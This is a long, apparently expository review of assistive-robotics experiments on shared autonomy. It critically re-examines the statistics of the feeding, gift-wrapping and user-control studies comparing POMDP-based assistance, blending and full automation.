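The differences in time and effort were very large, with a partial eta squared of about 0.67 for time and 0.76 for both mode switches and joystick input. The two effort figures are slightly inflated because full automation involves no mode switches or joystick input. Still, the number of mode switches under POMDP-based assistance did not differ significantly from the zero under full automation, and 8 of the 22 participants never switched modes in their five attempts with POMDP-based assistance.

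The success rate is much weaker evidence. Its partial eta squared is only about 0.18, and the p-value for POMDP-based assistance against blending is 0.0498, barely under the 0.05 threshold. Each person made five attempts, so one more or one fewer successful bite could have pushed the p-value above 0.05.

The reported statistics also appear to include a participant who had no blending data. Javdani and his co-authors give F(2.33, 49.00) for success. In this kind of analysis, dividing the second number by the first gives the number of participants minus one. The result here is 21, which suggests 22 participants, and the tests for time, mode switches and joystick input give the same answer. But a standard repeated-measures analysis drops anyone who lacks a value for one of the methods, which would leave 21 people and a ratio of 20. The researchers may have filled the gap with an estimate, but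 they do not explain what they did. One person could not have produced the large differences in time and mode switches, but could easily have decided a result as close to the 0.05 threshold as p = 0.0498.

### More liked, though less in control

Participants liked POMDP-based assistance more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006). The evidence for the ranking is stronger. With six pairs of methods to compare, the Holm-Bonferroni correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, and the ranking result meets this threshold. The liking result meets it only if 0.012 was already adjusted for the six comparisons, which is probably the case because the researchers call it significant after correction.

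The preference was clear on average but far from unanimous. For rankings without ties, the test statistic (χ² = 10.31) fixes how far the average ranks lie from the midpoint of 2.5. With *n* = 21 people and *k* = 4 methods,

$$\sum_j \left(\bar R_j - 2.5\right)^2 = \frac{k(k+1)}{12n}\,\chi^2 = \frac{20 \times 10.31}{12 \times 21} \approx 0.82$$

Here the sum runs over the four methods and *R̄* is a method's average rank. The average ranks of POMDP-based assistance and blending differed by at most about 1.3 places out of a possible 3, and by that much only if the other two methods both averaged exactly 2.5. The same figures imply an average correlation of only about 0.12 between two participants' rankings, so many people must have ranked the methods in quite different orders.

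Users did not rank POMDP-based assistance significantly above direct teleoperation, although they were much faster with it and used much less joystick input. With only 21 participants, this result does not show that users were indifferent between the two. The study found a preference for one kind of assistance over another, but did not establish a preference for assistance over no assistance.

Javdani and his co-authors predicted that people would rank a method higher the more it assisted them, from direct teleoperation (least) through blending and POMDP-based assistance to full automation (most). They conclude that the rankings support this, but that overstates the evidence, since only one of the six pairs of methods differed significantly in the predicted direction. On average, participants ranked direct teleoperation above both blending and full automation, though not significantly, and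 blending came last in both ranking and liking.

As predicted, participants felt less in control with each step towards more assistance, and all six pairwise differences were significant. Participants in the grasping study also felt less in control with POMDP-based assistance than with blending, so loss of control does not explain why preferences differed between the two experiments. Participants in the feeding study seem to have gained more in return for the control they gave up than those in the grasping study.

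Ratings of "The robot did what I wanted" and "My goals were perceived accurately" did not differ significantly between methods. This is odd, because under full automation the software did not infer which bite the participant wanted. Participants' ratings of full automation on these two statements varied widely, so some participants may have been happy with any bite. The statements are evidently a poor test of how well a robot infers goals.

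### Full automation: fastest, but it chose the bite

Full automation was significantly faster than every other method, yet participants tended to prefer steering by themselves. Many said they disliked having no choice of bite. One called full automation the fastest and easiest method but complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". If the software chose independently of the participant, it would pick the bite they wanted in about one attempt in three, or fewer than two of the five.

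This makes full automation a weak comparison for the other methods. Participants said which bite they wanted when using the other three methods, so the researchers could have asked them under full automation too and had someone relay the choice to the robot. A fully automatic robot that fetched the right marshmallow might have ranked much higher. Araya's researchers tested a simulated kitchen where people chose their meal before the robots took over, and participants generally preferred full automation for routine tasks.

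The wording of the questionnaire may also have lowered the ratings for full automation. Participants did not rate it as significantly quicker than any other method, although it took the least time. The statement they rated was "I was able to accomplish the tasks quickly", and someone who has only watched may not feel that they accomplished anything. Similarly, the statement on liking was about what they would want "if I were going to teleoperate a robotic arm", which full automation does not let them do.

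Blame for failures is another possible reason. Participants who miss a bite while steering alone can blame their own aim and correct it next time, but when the robot has done everything, the miss is the robot's fault and they can do nothing about it. This would fit Kim and colleagues' suggestion that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than one in the robot's. The feeding questionnaire had no question about blame, so we can't tell from it how much this affected the rankings.

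Success rates under full automation are also hard to interpret. With the other methods, success meant spearing the bite the participant had named, but under full automation nobody named one, so success can only have meant that the robot speared the bite it had chosen. Even by this easier standard, the average success rate was slightly lower than with POMDP-based assistance, though not significantly. The researchers think that participants who were steering could correct small camera or motor errors, which nobody could do when the robot worked alone.

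### Blending helped after the hard part was over

Javdani and his co-authors were surprised that blending did poorly, because it had done well in several earlier studies. They attribute this to timing. The tedious part of lining up the fork was turning its tip to face downward, which came at the beginning. With blending, the robot began to help only when the fork was close to the bites, and by then the participant had usually done the turning. One person commented that "most of the hard work was done by me". Another said of the POMDP-based method that "having help earlier with fork orientation was best".

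The researchers also plotted the size of the robot's motion relative to the user's input over the course of an attempt. With blending, this ratio was zero at first. With POMDP-based assistance, the robot helped throughout, but the ratio fell towards the end. Many participants gave little input until the robot had brought the fork over the plate and turned it, and then steered to the bite they wanted.

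Turning the fork is tedious mainly because the user has to switch modes. Someone who starts in the Mico's horizontal mode has to press the button twice before they can tip the fork, once more to return to the horizontal mode, and once more to change the height. Herlant and colleagues measured one to three seconds per switch with a slightly different joystick. At that speed, these four switches would take 4 to 12 seconds.

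Experience does not seem to remove the annoyance. One of the people Herlant and colleagues interviewed had used a JACO for more than three years and still complained of "too many mobilizations and too many movements". In their experiment with household tasks, participants rated pouring from a pitcher and unscrewing a jar as harder than dialling 911, and the time spent switching distinguished the hardest task from the easiest better than the number of switches did. One participant said that "circular motion is hard", and turning a fork to point downward is a circular motion.

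Herlant and colleagues also ran an online experiment on how people avoid changing modes. Fifteen people moved a dot across a map with the arrow keys, in one mode for left and right and another for up and down. They pressed the space bar to change modes, and each change took effect after a delay of zero, one or two seconds. On one map, the shortest route led through a narrow tunnel and required many mode changes, while a longer route required fewer. Without a delay, nearly everyone took the tunnel. With a one-second delay, some people took the longer route. Only five people used that map, so this is not strong evidence, but it suggests that people will accept a worse route to avoid changing modes. Some participants in the feeding experiment may have accepted the robot's route for the same reason, even if they would have preferred to move the fork differently.

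However, the time spent changing modes cannot account for the whole difference between the methods. If mode changes took up 17.4% of the time, as in the household tasks, removing them all would have saved about 7 seconds of a 43-second blending attempt, but the gap between the methods was about 24 seconds.

Much of the remainder probably comes from moving along several axes at once, which modal control does not allow. Suppose someone needs 8 seconds to slide the fork over the plate, 6 to change its height and 7 to tip it. Done one after another, these movements take 21 seconds plus the time for mode switches. A robot that makes all three at once, at the same speeds, needs only 8. POMDP-based assistance moves the hand towards the targets along every axis from the start, so it reduces mode switches even though its cost function does not include them.

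Herlant and colleagues had suggested extramodal assistance, in which the user controls a single mode and the robot handles everything else. The eight participants who never changed modes used POMDP-based assistance in much this way. Once the fork points down at the right height, the user can choose between bites on a plate by sliding it horizontally. But as Herlant and colleagues noted, the robot's mistakes take more effort to fix with this kind of help, because the user has to change modes, correct the mistake and change back.

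### Why the result differed from grasping

Javdani and his co-authors had expected people to be more willing to give up control on harder tasks, based on You and Hauser's experiment and the one with the HERB robot. The feeding result fits this idea, but the team's two experiments differ in several other ways, any of which could have contributed.

In the grasping study, nobody had to change modes, and the robot did all the turning of the hand, even with blending. Participants using blending had to steer for a while without help, but the steering was easy. In the feeding study, blending left people to do the turning themselves, which was the hardest part.

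The time savings were also larger in the feeding study. In the few grasping attempts that the researchers plotted, POMDP-based assistance took about 7 or 8 seconds, while blending took about 14. Saving roughly 24 seconds on each of five bites is much harder to ignore.

The participants in the grasping study were all roboticists, while the feeding study recruited from the local community. People in the feeding study also made five recorded attempts with each method instead of three, which gave them slightly longer to learn what the arm would do. They had practised beforehand only with direct teleoperation, so prior practice is unlikely to have favoured the POMDP-based method. Because the researchers changed all of this at once, comparing the two studies cannot show which change mattered most.

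The preference for blending in the grasping study was not significant, while the preference for the POMDP-based help in the feeding study was, so the contrast between the two studies is less sharp than a complete reversal of opinion.

### The pull against fine adjustment

POMDP-based assistance had a flaw that shows most clearly in a task like spearing a small marshmallow. The robot steers the fork to where the camera located the bite. Javdani and his co-authors report that if this location is slightly wrong, the robot continually pushes the fork back to it as the participant tries to correct the error.

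This is compatible with their claim that the help fades near the target so that the user can adjust the final position, because the help reaches zero only at the estimated target. Near that point, the pull grows with the fork's distance from it. Suppose that the software is certain of the goal, that full help moves the hand at 5 cm/s, and that the help begins to fade 5 cm from the target, as in the earlier examples. If the estimated location is 1.5 cm to the left of the real bite, the help pulls a fork directly above the bite to the left at 1.5 cm/s.

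To keep the fork in place, the participant must keep holding the joystick slightly to the right. If they let go, the fork drifts almost a centimetre towards the wrong location in the first second. While holding the stick there, they must also press and hold its button to tell the robot that the fork is ready. Doing both is awkward for anyone, and may be impossible for someone with limited use of their hands.

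Some participants managed the correction anyway, since POMDP-based assistance had the highest average success rate of the four methods. The researchers suggested that the software could detect fine adjustments and reduce its help. A controller could treat steady pressure in one direction near the target as evidence that the camera was wrong about the location. The 2017 controller could use such pressure only as evidence about which bite the user wanted.

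Blending with distance-based confidence would not avoid this problem, because it gives the robot its largest share of control near the target. If help started 20 cm from the estimated location, the robot's weight at 1.5 cm would be about 0.93, so the participant's push would keep only about 7% of its strength.

### Did people like hedging, or just early help?

In the blending baseline, confidence depends only on the fork's distance from the bites, however certain the software is about which bite the person wants. Javdani and his co-authors attribute the late help under blending to uncertainty about the goal, writing that the goal predictor could not confidently predict the user's goal for 69% of the time. But that figure measures how long the fork was too far from the bites for help to begin, not how long the software was unsure.

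The POMDP-based controller was designed to help at the start, when the baseline was designed to give no help. It also hedged over all three bites instead of aiming for a single one as the baseline did. Because the experiment changed both things at once, it cannot separate the benefit of hedging from the benefit of helping early.

Most of the benefit in this task could well have come from early help, because the three bites were on the same plate and the fork had to point downward for each of them. Suppose the bites are in a row, 5 cm apart, and the fork starts 30 cm away. A controller that hedges over three equally likely bites moves the fork towards the middle one and tips it down, and so does one that guesses the middle bite. If the person wants the bite on the right, both leave them with a 5 cm sideways correction in a single mode. Guessing the left bite would leave a 10 cm correction,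 but the guess would change as soon as the person steered to the right. In each case, the robot would have finished turning the fork before the wrong guess made much difference.

Hedging should matter more when the goals are far apart or need different movements. If participants in the feeding experiment had been able to choose between spearing a marshmallow and grasping a cup from the side, a wrong early guess would have turned the hand the wrong way, and they would have had to undo the turn.

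There is a good argument that the advantage in the feeding experiment does belong to the POMDP approach, because hedging makes early help possible. Designers of predict-then-blend controllers make the robot wait because helping towards the wrong goal can waste much more time than helping towards the right one saves. Each of three equally likely bites has a probability of only a third, so measuring confidence by probability would not have made the help come much earlier. The POMDP-based controller can safely help at once because the motion it chooses suits all three bites.

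This argument explains why a designer might choose the POMDP approach, but it does not show that participants would have noticed the difference. Adding two methods to the experiment would test this directly. The first would help from the start, at the same strength as the POMDP-based controller, but aim only for the most likely bite. If people did as well with it as with the POMDP-based controller and liked it as much, early help would be the main cause of the result. The second would hedge over all the bites but start helping only when the fork was close to the plate. If hedging matters by itself, people should still prefer this method to blending.

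The researchers also conclude that the timing of the help mattered more than the amount. Their experiment does not establish this, because POMDP-based assistance gave both more and earlier help than blending. The comments about the fork make the timing explanation plausible, as does blending's average ranking below direct teleoperation, which suggests that late help was no better than none. Javdani and his co-authors go further and say that helping users only with the part they could do well by themselves added to their frustration.

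## The gift-wrapping study: hedging avoids collisions but takes longer

In the grasping and feeding studies, the person steered the robot, so both were heading for the same object. The 2017 preprint by Javdani and colleagues also describes a third experiment, in which a person and a robot work side by side. They share a set of objects but cannot use the same one at once, so to stay out of the way, the robot has to infer where the person is going. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) first reported this experiment. The two accounts differ in some of their statistical tests.

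### The same idea turned round

When a person steers the robot, the POMDP-based controller averages the motions towards all the goals, weighted by its belief about the person's goal. When the person and the robot work side by side, the controller keeps the same kind of belief. For each box the person might be going to, it picks the nearest other box that the robot still has to work on. The robot then follows the average of the motions towards these boxes, weighted by the belief.

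Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, later tested this controller in simulation. They write the weight of a box *r* as

$$w(r) = \sum_{g\,:\,F(g)=r} b(g)$$

Here *b(g)* is the probability that the person is going to box *g*, and *F(g)* is the robot's pick in that case.

Suppose boxes A, B, C and D stand in a row, and the robot's hand is nearest to B and second nearest to C. The robot's belief about which box the person is going to is 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D. The robot would pick B if the person is going to A, C or D, so B gets a weight of 0.7. It would pick C if the person is going to B, so C gets the remaining 0.3. The robot therefore moves mostly towards B. If the person then reaches for B and its probability rises to 0.8, the weights become 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C, and the robot veers towards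 C.

While all of the robot's boxes are still unfinished, it gives weight only to the two nearest. It heads mainly for the nearest box until the person is more likely than not to want it. With four boxes and no information about the person, the nearest gets a weight of 0.75, so the robot can start moving immediately.

The software infers the person's goal by tracking their hand with a depth camera and applying Dragan and Srinivasa's route-based rule from 2012. The rule suits this task better than it suits assisted steering because here only the person moves their hand.

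Pellegrinelli and her co-authors also had a different reason for using hindsight optimization, which never moves the robot just to learn the goal. They assumed that the robot's actions do not affect the person's movements, so the robot could not learn anything by probing.

### Four boxes and three robots

Four boxes stood in a row on a table between the participant and HERB, the robot from the 2012 blending experiment. The participant tied a bow around each box with the ribbon underneath it, and the robot stamped the top of each box with a marker. Both could do the boxes in any order. Nobody told the participants to avoid the robot, but its hand got in their way if they tried to tie a bow on the box it was stamping.

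The robot chose its boxes by one of three methods:

- **Fixed order:** the robot stamped the boxes in a random order chosen beforehand and ignored the person.
- **Predict-and-commit:** the robot waited until the probability of one box reached 50%, then chose a different box and stamped it. It did not monitor the person again until it had finished that stamp.
- **POMDP-based:** the robot used the weighted average described above and updated it continually.

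Predict-and-commit, which the researchers call "predict-then-act", differs from the predict-then-blend control of the steering experiments. In this study, the person gave the robot no commands, so there was nothing to blend. The robot also kept to its chosen box even if the person reached for it, whereas a blending controller can revise its guess while the arm moves.

The 28 participants (14 women and 14 men, average age 24) each did the whole task three times, once with each method, in counterbalanced order. The analysis covers 26 people because two did not follow the instructions. Hand tracking failed for five others, so the distance measures cover only 21.

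### Near misses and contacts

The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the participant's hand, even without contact. They chose this threshold after watching people do the task before the study.

Participants spent no time in collision under the POMDP-based method, compared with an average of 0.44% of the trial under predict-and-commit, or about a quarter of a second per minute. This difference was significant (p = 0.033), but the difference in minimum distance between the hands during a trial was not (p = 0.257).

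The number of people who had a collision is easier to interpret. Pellegrinelli and her co-authors report it for all 26 participants in a breakdown of the questionnaire ratings.

| | Fixed order | Predict-and-commit | POMDP-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Robot's time to stamp all boxes | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

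A sign test on eight people against none gives p = 0.008 before correction for multiple comparisons, so the advantage is probably real. But the researchers overstate it when they write that the method never collides with the human. With no collisions in 26 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about one trial in nine.

They credit the result to continual monitoring, which is plausible, but how much the hedging contributed is unclear. The POMDP-based robot both monitored the person continually and hedged across several boxes, while predict-and-commit did neither during a stamp. A robot that kept updating its single best guess and changed direction to match might have avoided most of the same collisions.

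### A slower robot

The POMDP-based robot took 18.2 seconds longer to stamp the four boxes than the fixed-order robot and 7.9 seconds longer than the predict-and-commit robot. All three robot times differed significantly from one another (p < 0.005).

Total time, measured until both the robot and the participant had finished, varied less between methods because the participant usually finished after the fixed-order robot but before the POMDP-based one. Pellegrinelli and her co-authors report that the total was significantly shorter with the fixed order than with either of the other methods, which did not differ significantly from each other. The published averages do not fit the reported difference between the fixed order and predict-and-commit. The fixed order was only 2 seconds faster, and the standard deviations were 14.1 and 7.1 seconds. The standard deviation of the participants' individual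 differences between the two methods must then be at least 7 seconds. This gives a paired t statistic of at most about 1.5, while a significant result with 26 people needs about 2.1.

In the 2017 preprint, predict-and-commit is significantly faster than the POMDP-based method in total time (p = 0.032). This result agrees better with the average times, which are 5.3 seconds apart.

### What counted as idle time

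Participants sometimes kept their hands still while the robot was stamping, for example because it was using the box they needed. This idle time averaged 0.46 seconds with the POMDP-based method and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order, or 0.9% and 2.8% of the participant's working time. The difference in percentages is significant in the 2016 paper but not in the 2017 preprint.

Pellegrinelli and her co-authors found a significant reduction in idling only compared with the fixed order. Yet in their abstract they present less idling as an advantage over predict-then-act methods, and Javdani and colleagues do the same in the abstract of the journal version.

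The measure also seems to leave out the time participants spent waiting for the robot at the end. If 0.46 seconds is 0.9% of a participant's working time, participants worked for roughly 50 seconds, while the robot needed about 65. They would typically have tied their last bow more than ten seconds before the robot finished. That wait is much longer than the 1.2 seconds of idling the method saved, but someone who has finished their own part may mind it less than an interruption. Total time matters more, though, for a team that has to finish the whole job before starting the next one.

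### Ratings followed the collisions

After each trial, participants answered eight questions on a seven-point scale, four about safety and four about how well they and the robot worked together. The answers agreed closely enough for the researchers to average them into one rating.

| Average rating | Fixed order | Predict-and-commit | POMDP-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without a collision | 5.63 | 5.39 | 5.31 |
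| Trials with a collision | 4.45 | 4.88 | none |
| All trials (calculated from the rows above) | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.31 |

Ratings were significantly lower after a collision (p = 0.018) but did not depend significantly on the method (p = 0.733). However, the comparison of methods adjusted for collisions. Avoiding them was the POMDP-based method's main advantage, so the adjustment removes the most likely reason for people to rate it higher. Without the adjustment, the POMDP-based method has the highest average rating, but only by 0.23 points over the fixed order, a small difference given that ratings typically varied by about a point from person to person.

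The collisions were also not assigned at random. People who work fast or reach across the table may collide more often and judge the robot differently for reasons other than the collisions.

The researchers predicted that people would prefer the POMDP-based method, but they concede that the ratings do not directly support this. The ratings could not have shown much about preference because the researchers never asked participants to choose between the methods, though they did collect spoken comments at the end. Control authority, which mattered so much in the steering studies, was barely an issue here because each participant kept full control of their own hands.

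### Does hedging reach goals faster?

The claim in the journal abstract that the method achieves goals faster than predict-then-act methods is based on the steering experiments. The POMDP-based robot was the slowest of the three in the gift-wrapping task, so the claim does not hold for hedging in general.

The results differ partly because of how much time early motion can save. In the feeding study, the robot's early help replaced slow work by the person, but in the gift-wrapping study, an early start could only reduce the robot's own waiting. The predict-and-commit robot took about 14.2 seconds per box and the fixed-order robot 11.6, so waiting for a confident prediction added at most about 2.6 seconds per box.

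The POMDP-based robot could avoid that wait, but it took 16.2 seconds per box. Pellegrinelli and her co-authors attribute this to continual replanning, which slowed the arm's movement. The other two robots also planned motions better. They used CHOMP, which optimizes the arm's whole path before it moves, while the POMDP-based robot chose one small motion at a time. The robots therefore differed in how they generated motion as well as in how they handled an unknown goal, so some of the lost time may have nothing to do with hedging.

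Bhatt and colleagues show how both kinds of delay can arise. They simulated a person labelling three packages while a robot arm stamped them, and used a search algorithm to find situations in which the controller does badly. They then recreated four of these situations with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements.

In one case, the person had just finished package 1 and the robot package 3, and the robot's hand was closer to package 2 than to package 1. The robot would choose package 2 if the person was going to package 1 or 3, and package 1 if the person was going to package 2. The software estimated that the person was more likely to be going to package 1 or 3 than to package 2, so the robot set off for package 2. The person was going there too, and the robot had to travel back to package 1. The software still counted package 1 among the person's possible goals, although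 the person had already labelled it, which made package 2 seem safer than it was.

In another situation, the software inferred the goal well, never giving a wrong one more than 30% probability. But the arm moved in a straight line between two parts of the table until it was close to hitting itself or reaching its joint limits, and it had to replan before continuing. A planner that checks the whole path in advance can avoid this.

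These examples do not show how often such delays happen, because the algorithm searched for bad cases. Bhatt and her co-authors describe them as rare and say a user study would need a very large number of participants to observe them.

People can do some of the avoiding themselves. The fixed-order robot ignored the participants, but more than half of them finished without a collision, and those who did gave it the highest ratings in the study. If they chose boxes with the robot's position in mind, this contradicts the assumption that people move independently of the robot. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) describes a similar result from a task in which people collected diamonds alongside a virtual robot. Participants rated a naive robot only 2.1 for taking account of the goal they wanted, compared with 4.0 and 3.7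 for two more responsive robots. The naive robot still did surprisingly well, which the paper attributes to people's ability to predict it and react quickly.

A robot that keeps changing direction to stay out of someone's way may be harder to predict. Pellegrinelli and her co-authors proposed adding a model of how the person infers the robot's goal, so that the software could account for how the robot's motion affects the person's next choice.

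## Why users keep or give up control: experiments since 2016

The 2015 grasping study left open four possible explanations for why someone might choose slower help: feeling less in control, an arm that does not follow the person's own route, too little practice, and differences between people.

Researchers have since tested the first explanation most thoroughly, by varying the robot's share of the motion and asking people how much in control they felt. A wheelchair experiment tested the second fairly directly. Differences between people appeared in several small experiments, though few were designed to measure them. The idea that practice would lead people to like fast help still rests mostly on comments.

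### Loss of felt control

This explanation combines two claims, that help makes people feel less in control and that they choose less help for that reason.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested the first claim with 24 people from a university participant pool, most of them under 25. Participants controlled a Kinova arm with a joystick that could also twist, so they could move the hand in all three dimensions without switching modes. The software was given the goal, and its command always pointed straight at it. The robot's share of control affected only the direction of motion. The user set the speed, even when the robot's share was 1 and it fully determined the direction, and the arm stopped when the user let go of the joystick.

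Participants grasped a small can ten times, in five pairs, without knowing the robot's share of control. After each pair, they said which attempt had more help. Most noticed a difference of 0.2 in the robot's share, but most missed a difference of 0.1. They also rated four statements about the second attempt, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Ratings of all four fell as the robot's share rose from 0 to 1, mainly in the middle of the range.

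Help can therefore reduce users' sense of control even when the robot is right about the goal and never moves by itself. The 2015 POMDP-based controller moved the arm while the joystick was still, which might reduce users' sense of control further, but this experiment did not include that kind of help.

Attempts in which people felt more in control also tended to have longer hand paths (a correlation of 0.52), which Collier and colleagues describe as a possible trade-off between control and performance. The correlation is hard to interpret because a larger assistance share straightens the path by design and also lowers the control ratings, so the two measures would move together even if neither affected the other. The calculation also treats 120 ratings from 24 people as independent. Some attempts with a large assistance share had nearly the shortest possible path and still got control ratings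 above the neutral point, so people can perform well and still feel in control.

Testing the second claim requires an experiment in which people choose how much help they get. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people adjusted a predict-then-blend controller until they were satisfied. They steered a Mico robotic arm to grasp a mug or a box, and to put a spoon into one of two bowls. Four were men with spinal cord injuries, who are among the intended users of such arms, and 13 were uninjured.

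The arbitration weight depended on the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum itself. Participants tried direct teleoperation and three preset levels of help, then asked for changes in words such as "more" or "little less", and an operator adjusted the three numbers. For example, if help begins at a confidence of 0.2 and reaches its maximum of 0.6 at a confidence of 0.7, the robot's share is 0.30 at a confidence of 0.45. One request for "more" lowers the first two numbers by 0.1 and raises the maximum by 0.1, so the share at the same confidence rises to 0.49. Because a request for "more" made help both earlier and stronger, readers cannot tell from the results which change participants wanted.

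Each person tuned the controller once per task, for 34 rounds in total. In 7 of them, the chosen setting was slower than the strongest preset by at least one standard error, and in 14 it needed more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that participants were not simply minimizing time or effort, because they had already tried the strongest preset. The 7 slower rounds are weak evidence for this. Each average came from about three attempts, and if the two settings were equally fast, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 6 of the 34 rounds.

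The second round of tuning gives better evidence. Uninjured participants chose less help than in the first round (p = 0.006), although their performance got worse as a result. Some people evidently turn down help that would make them faster. The questionnaire did not cover whether they did so to feel more in control, so that motive is an inference.

Collier and colleagues gave their 24 participants a dial that set the robot's share of control, which they could turn at any time. Each person made eight attempts to grasp a thin water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, after being told that time did not matter. The robot's average share was close to 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 attempts. But the dial started at 0.5, and participants never touched it in two-thirds of the attempts, so the figure may be weak evidence of what they wanted. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial while steering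 was too demanding.

People chose nearly full help (an average share close to 1) in 20.3% of attempts and turned the help off completely in only 4.7%, even though they had no reason to hurry and most had felt least in control when the share was high. However, the 39 attempts near full help could have come from as few as five people. The published analysis does not compare each person's ratings with their dial settings, so the second claim remains open.

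The dial study also did not involve rotating the hand. Collier and Admoni predicted in an earlier poster on the project, *Uncovering People's Preferences for Robot Autonomy in Assistive Teleoperation*, that people would want more help with rotating the hand than with moving it from place to place. Comments in the feeding study suggest the same.

Other recent results weaken the link between felt control and preference. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), 12 people compared three ways of controlling a prosthesis. Manual control scored highest for feeling in control, at 4.17 out of 5, against 3.25 and 2.25 for the two more automated modes. But it got only 3 of the 12 votes for preferred mode, while the others got 4.5 each. A gap of 1.5 votes doesn't show that people disliked manual control, but manual control should have won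 easily if felt control decided preference.

People can also feel in control without steering. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants rated four levels of robot autonomy for use at home. They still felt largely in control of a robot that acted on its own if they had programmed it themselves. They felt less in control when a third party took part in programming or operating the robot. They wanted significantly more control in risky situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

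*Control Without Control* (2026) reports interviews with users of two assistive robots. In 11 of 15 relevant responses about one robot and 13 of 15 about the other, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to what they were doing, without any explicit command. Mistakes, such as offering a bite too early, reduced this feeling. Some participants still wanted to give explicit signals, and others preferred a robot that did not adapt because it was more consistent. The comments suggest that an arm moving by itself may bother people less if its motion obviously follows from theirs, but the interviews did not test this.

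The timing of a takeover may also matter. In a study by Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), 30 people steered two robot arms at once while software estimated from their faces, heart signals and arm movements whether they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. If the signs persisted for a second, the software took over one arm completely and moved it to the object, while the person kept control of the other. Participants reported about as much control as they did without help, but a study of 30 people can't rule out that the takeovers reduced their sense of control. *Affective Shared Autonomy* describes the system as a prototype.

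### Help that takes a different route

One participant in the 2015 grasping study pushed against the help because they wanted the robot to take a different route. Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the direction the user pushes and the direction the robot's hand moves, which could connect this kind of resistance with how much control users feel they have. They base the measure on the comparator model, a theory from cognitive science that says people compare the result they expect from an action with what actually happens, and feel less in control when the two differ noticeably.

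The angle depends on the robot's share and how far its route departs from the user's. The angles below assume the two commands are equally strong.

| Robot's share | Robot's direction 20° from the user's | Robot's direction 60° from the user's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 5° | 14° |
| 0.50 | 10° | 30° |
| 0.75 | 15° | 46° |
| 1 | 20° | 60° |

A user disagrees less with a robot that has full control and takes a route 20° from theirs than with one that shares control equally and takes a route 60° from theirs. If the comparator model is right, a robot that took the user's preferred route could do most of the task without making them feel much less in control.

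In the experiment, attempts with larger average angles received lower ratings of control. But Collier and her co-authors varied the robot's share of control, not its route, and a larger share both widens the angle and lowers the ratings. Their data are consistent with the route explanation, but they didn't test it separately.

*Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a more direct test, with a powered wheelchair. People never drive exactly the same path twice, and most of the variation is harmless. The study compared no help, continuous correction, and help only where the task required precision. People felt significantly less in control with continuous correction than with either alternative. The selective help preserved their natural variation without making them worse at the parts that required precision.

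This supports the route explanation, at least for how much control users felt they had. The selective mode also gave less help overall, so the amount of help could explain some of the difference. Driving a wheelchair also differs from steering a gripper, because the driver sits in the machine and feels every correction.

Some people, however, will even change their goal to suit the robot. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, asked 51 people from the local community to clear two bottles off a table by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Each participant first chose which bottle to take, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice for the robot. This simulates a robot that has information the user lacks, for example that one bottle is too heavy.

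The joystick inputs did not move the arm directly in this experiment. The robot chose every motion and treated the inputs as evidence of what the person wanted. Each participant used one of three versions:

- **Fixed:** the robot always went to its own bottle.
- **Following the user:** the robot inferred the user's goal and helped towards it, as in POMDP-based assistance.
- **Mutual adaptation:** the robot tried to lead the user to its own bottle, but gave in to users who insisted on theirs.

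The third version estimated each person's adaptability, the probability that they would switch to the robot's goal after noticing it. If the software starts with five equally likely values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, its average estimate is 0.5. If the robot then moves towards its own bottle and the person clearly keeps pushing towards theirs, the average falls to 0.25, and after a second refusal to about 0.17. The robot scored 11 points for reaching its own bottle and 10 for reaching the user's, and lost up to 0.32 for each step of disagreement. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, three steps of open disagreement lost slightly less than the extra point the robot gained if the person then gave way, while four lost more.

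Of the 16 people who used this version, 12 went along with the robot in at least one of their three attempts. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed bottles. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the fixed one (p = 0.010), but not significantly more or less than the robot that followed the user.

This weakens the idea that people always want the robot to do things their way. Participants had little reason to insist, though, because nothing depended on which bottle they took first. The researchers had told people in the two adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. In 2015, one participant complained about the POMDP-based help in almost the same words without having been warned. The description of the experiment mentions no such warning for the fixed group, so surprise could account for part of their lower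 trust. Nikolaidis and his co-authors measured trust and how well people thought they had worked with the robot, but each person used only one version, so nobody could say which they preferred.

### Unfamiliarity

To test whether people come to like POMDP-based help with practice, researchers would have to let them use both it and blending over several sessions and ask each time which they prefer.

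In the tuning experiment by Gopinath and colleagues, participants set the level of help twice. If unfamiliarity made them cautious, they should have asked for more help the second time. The injured participants did (p = 0.020), but the uninjured ones asked for less. The second round used a different task and started from the setting each person had chosen in the first, so practice was not the only change.

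The uninjured participants may also have become better at steering, as the manual users did in the three-week study by Kim and colleagues. Using an assisted arm is also practice in steering, so it could make people like the help more because they understand it, or less because they no longer need it. Which effect is stronger may depend on how well the person can learn to steer.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also found mixed results. Twelve people followed the robot's choice at some point, but three of them had returned to their own bottle by the last attempt.

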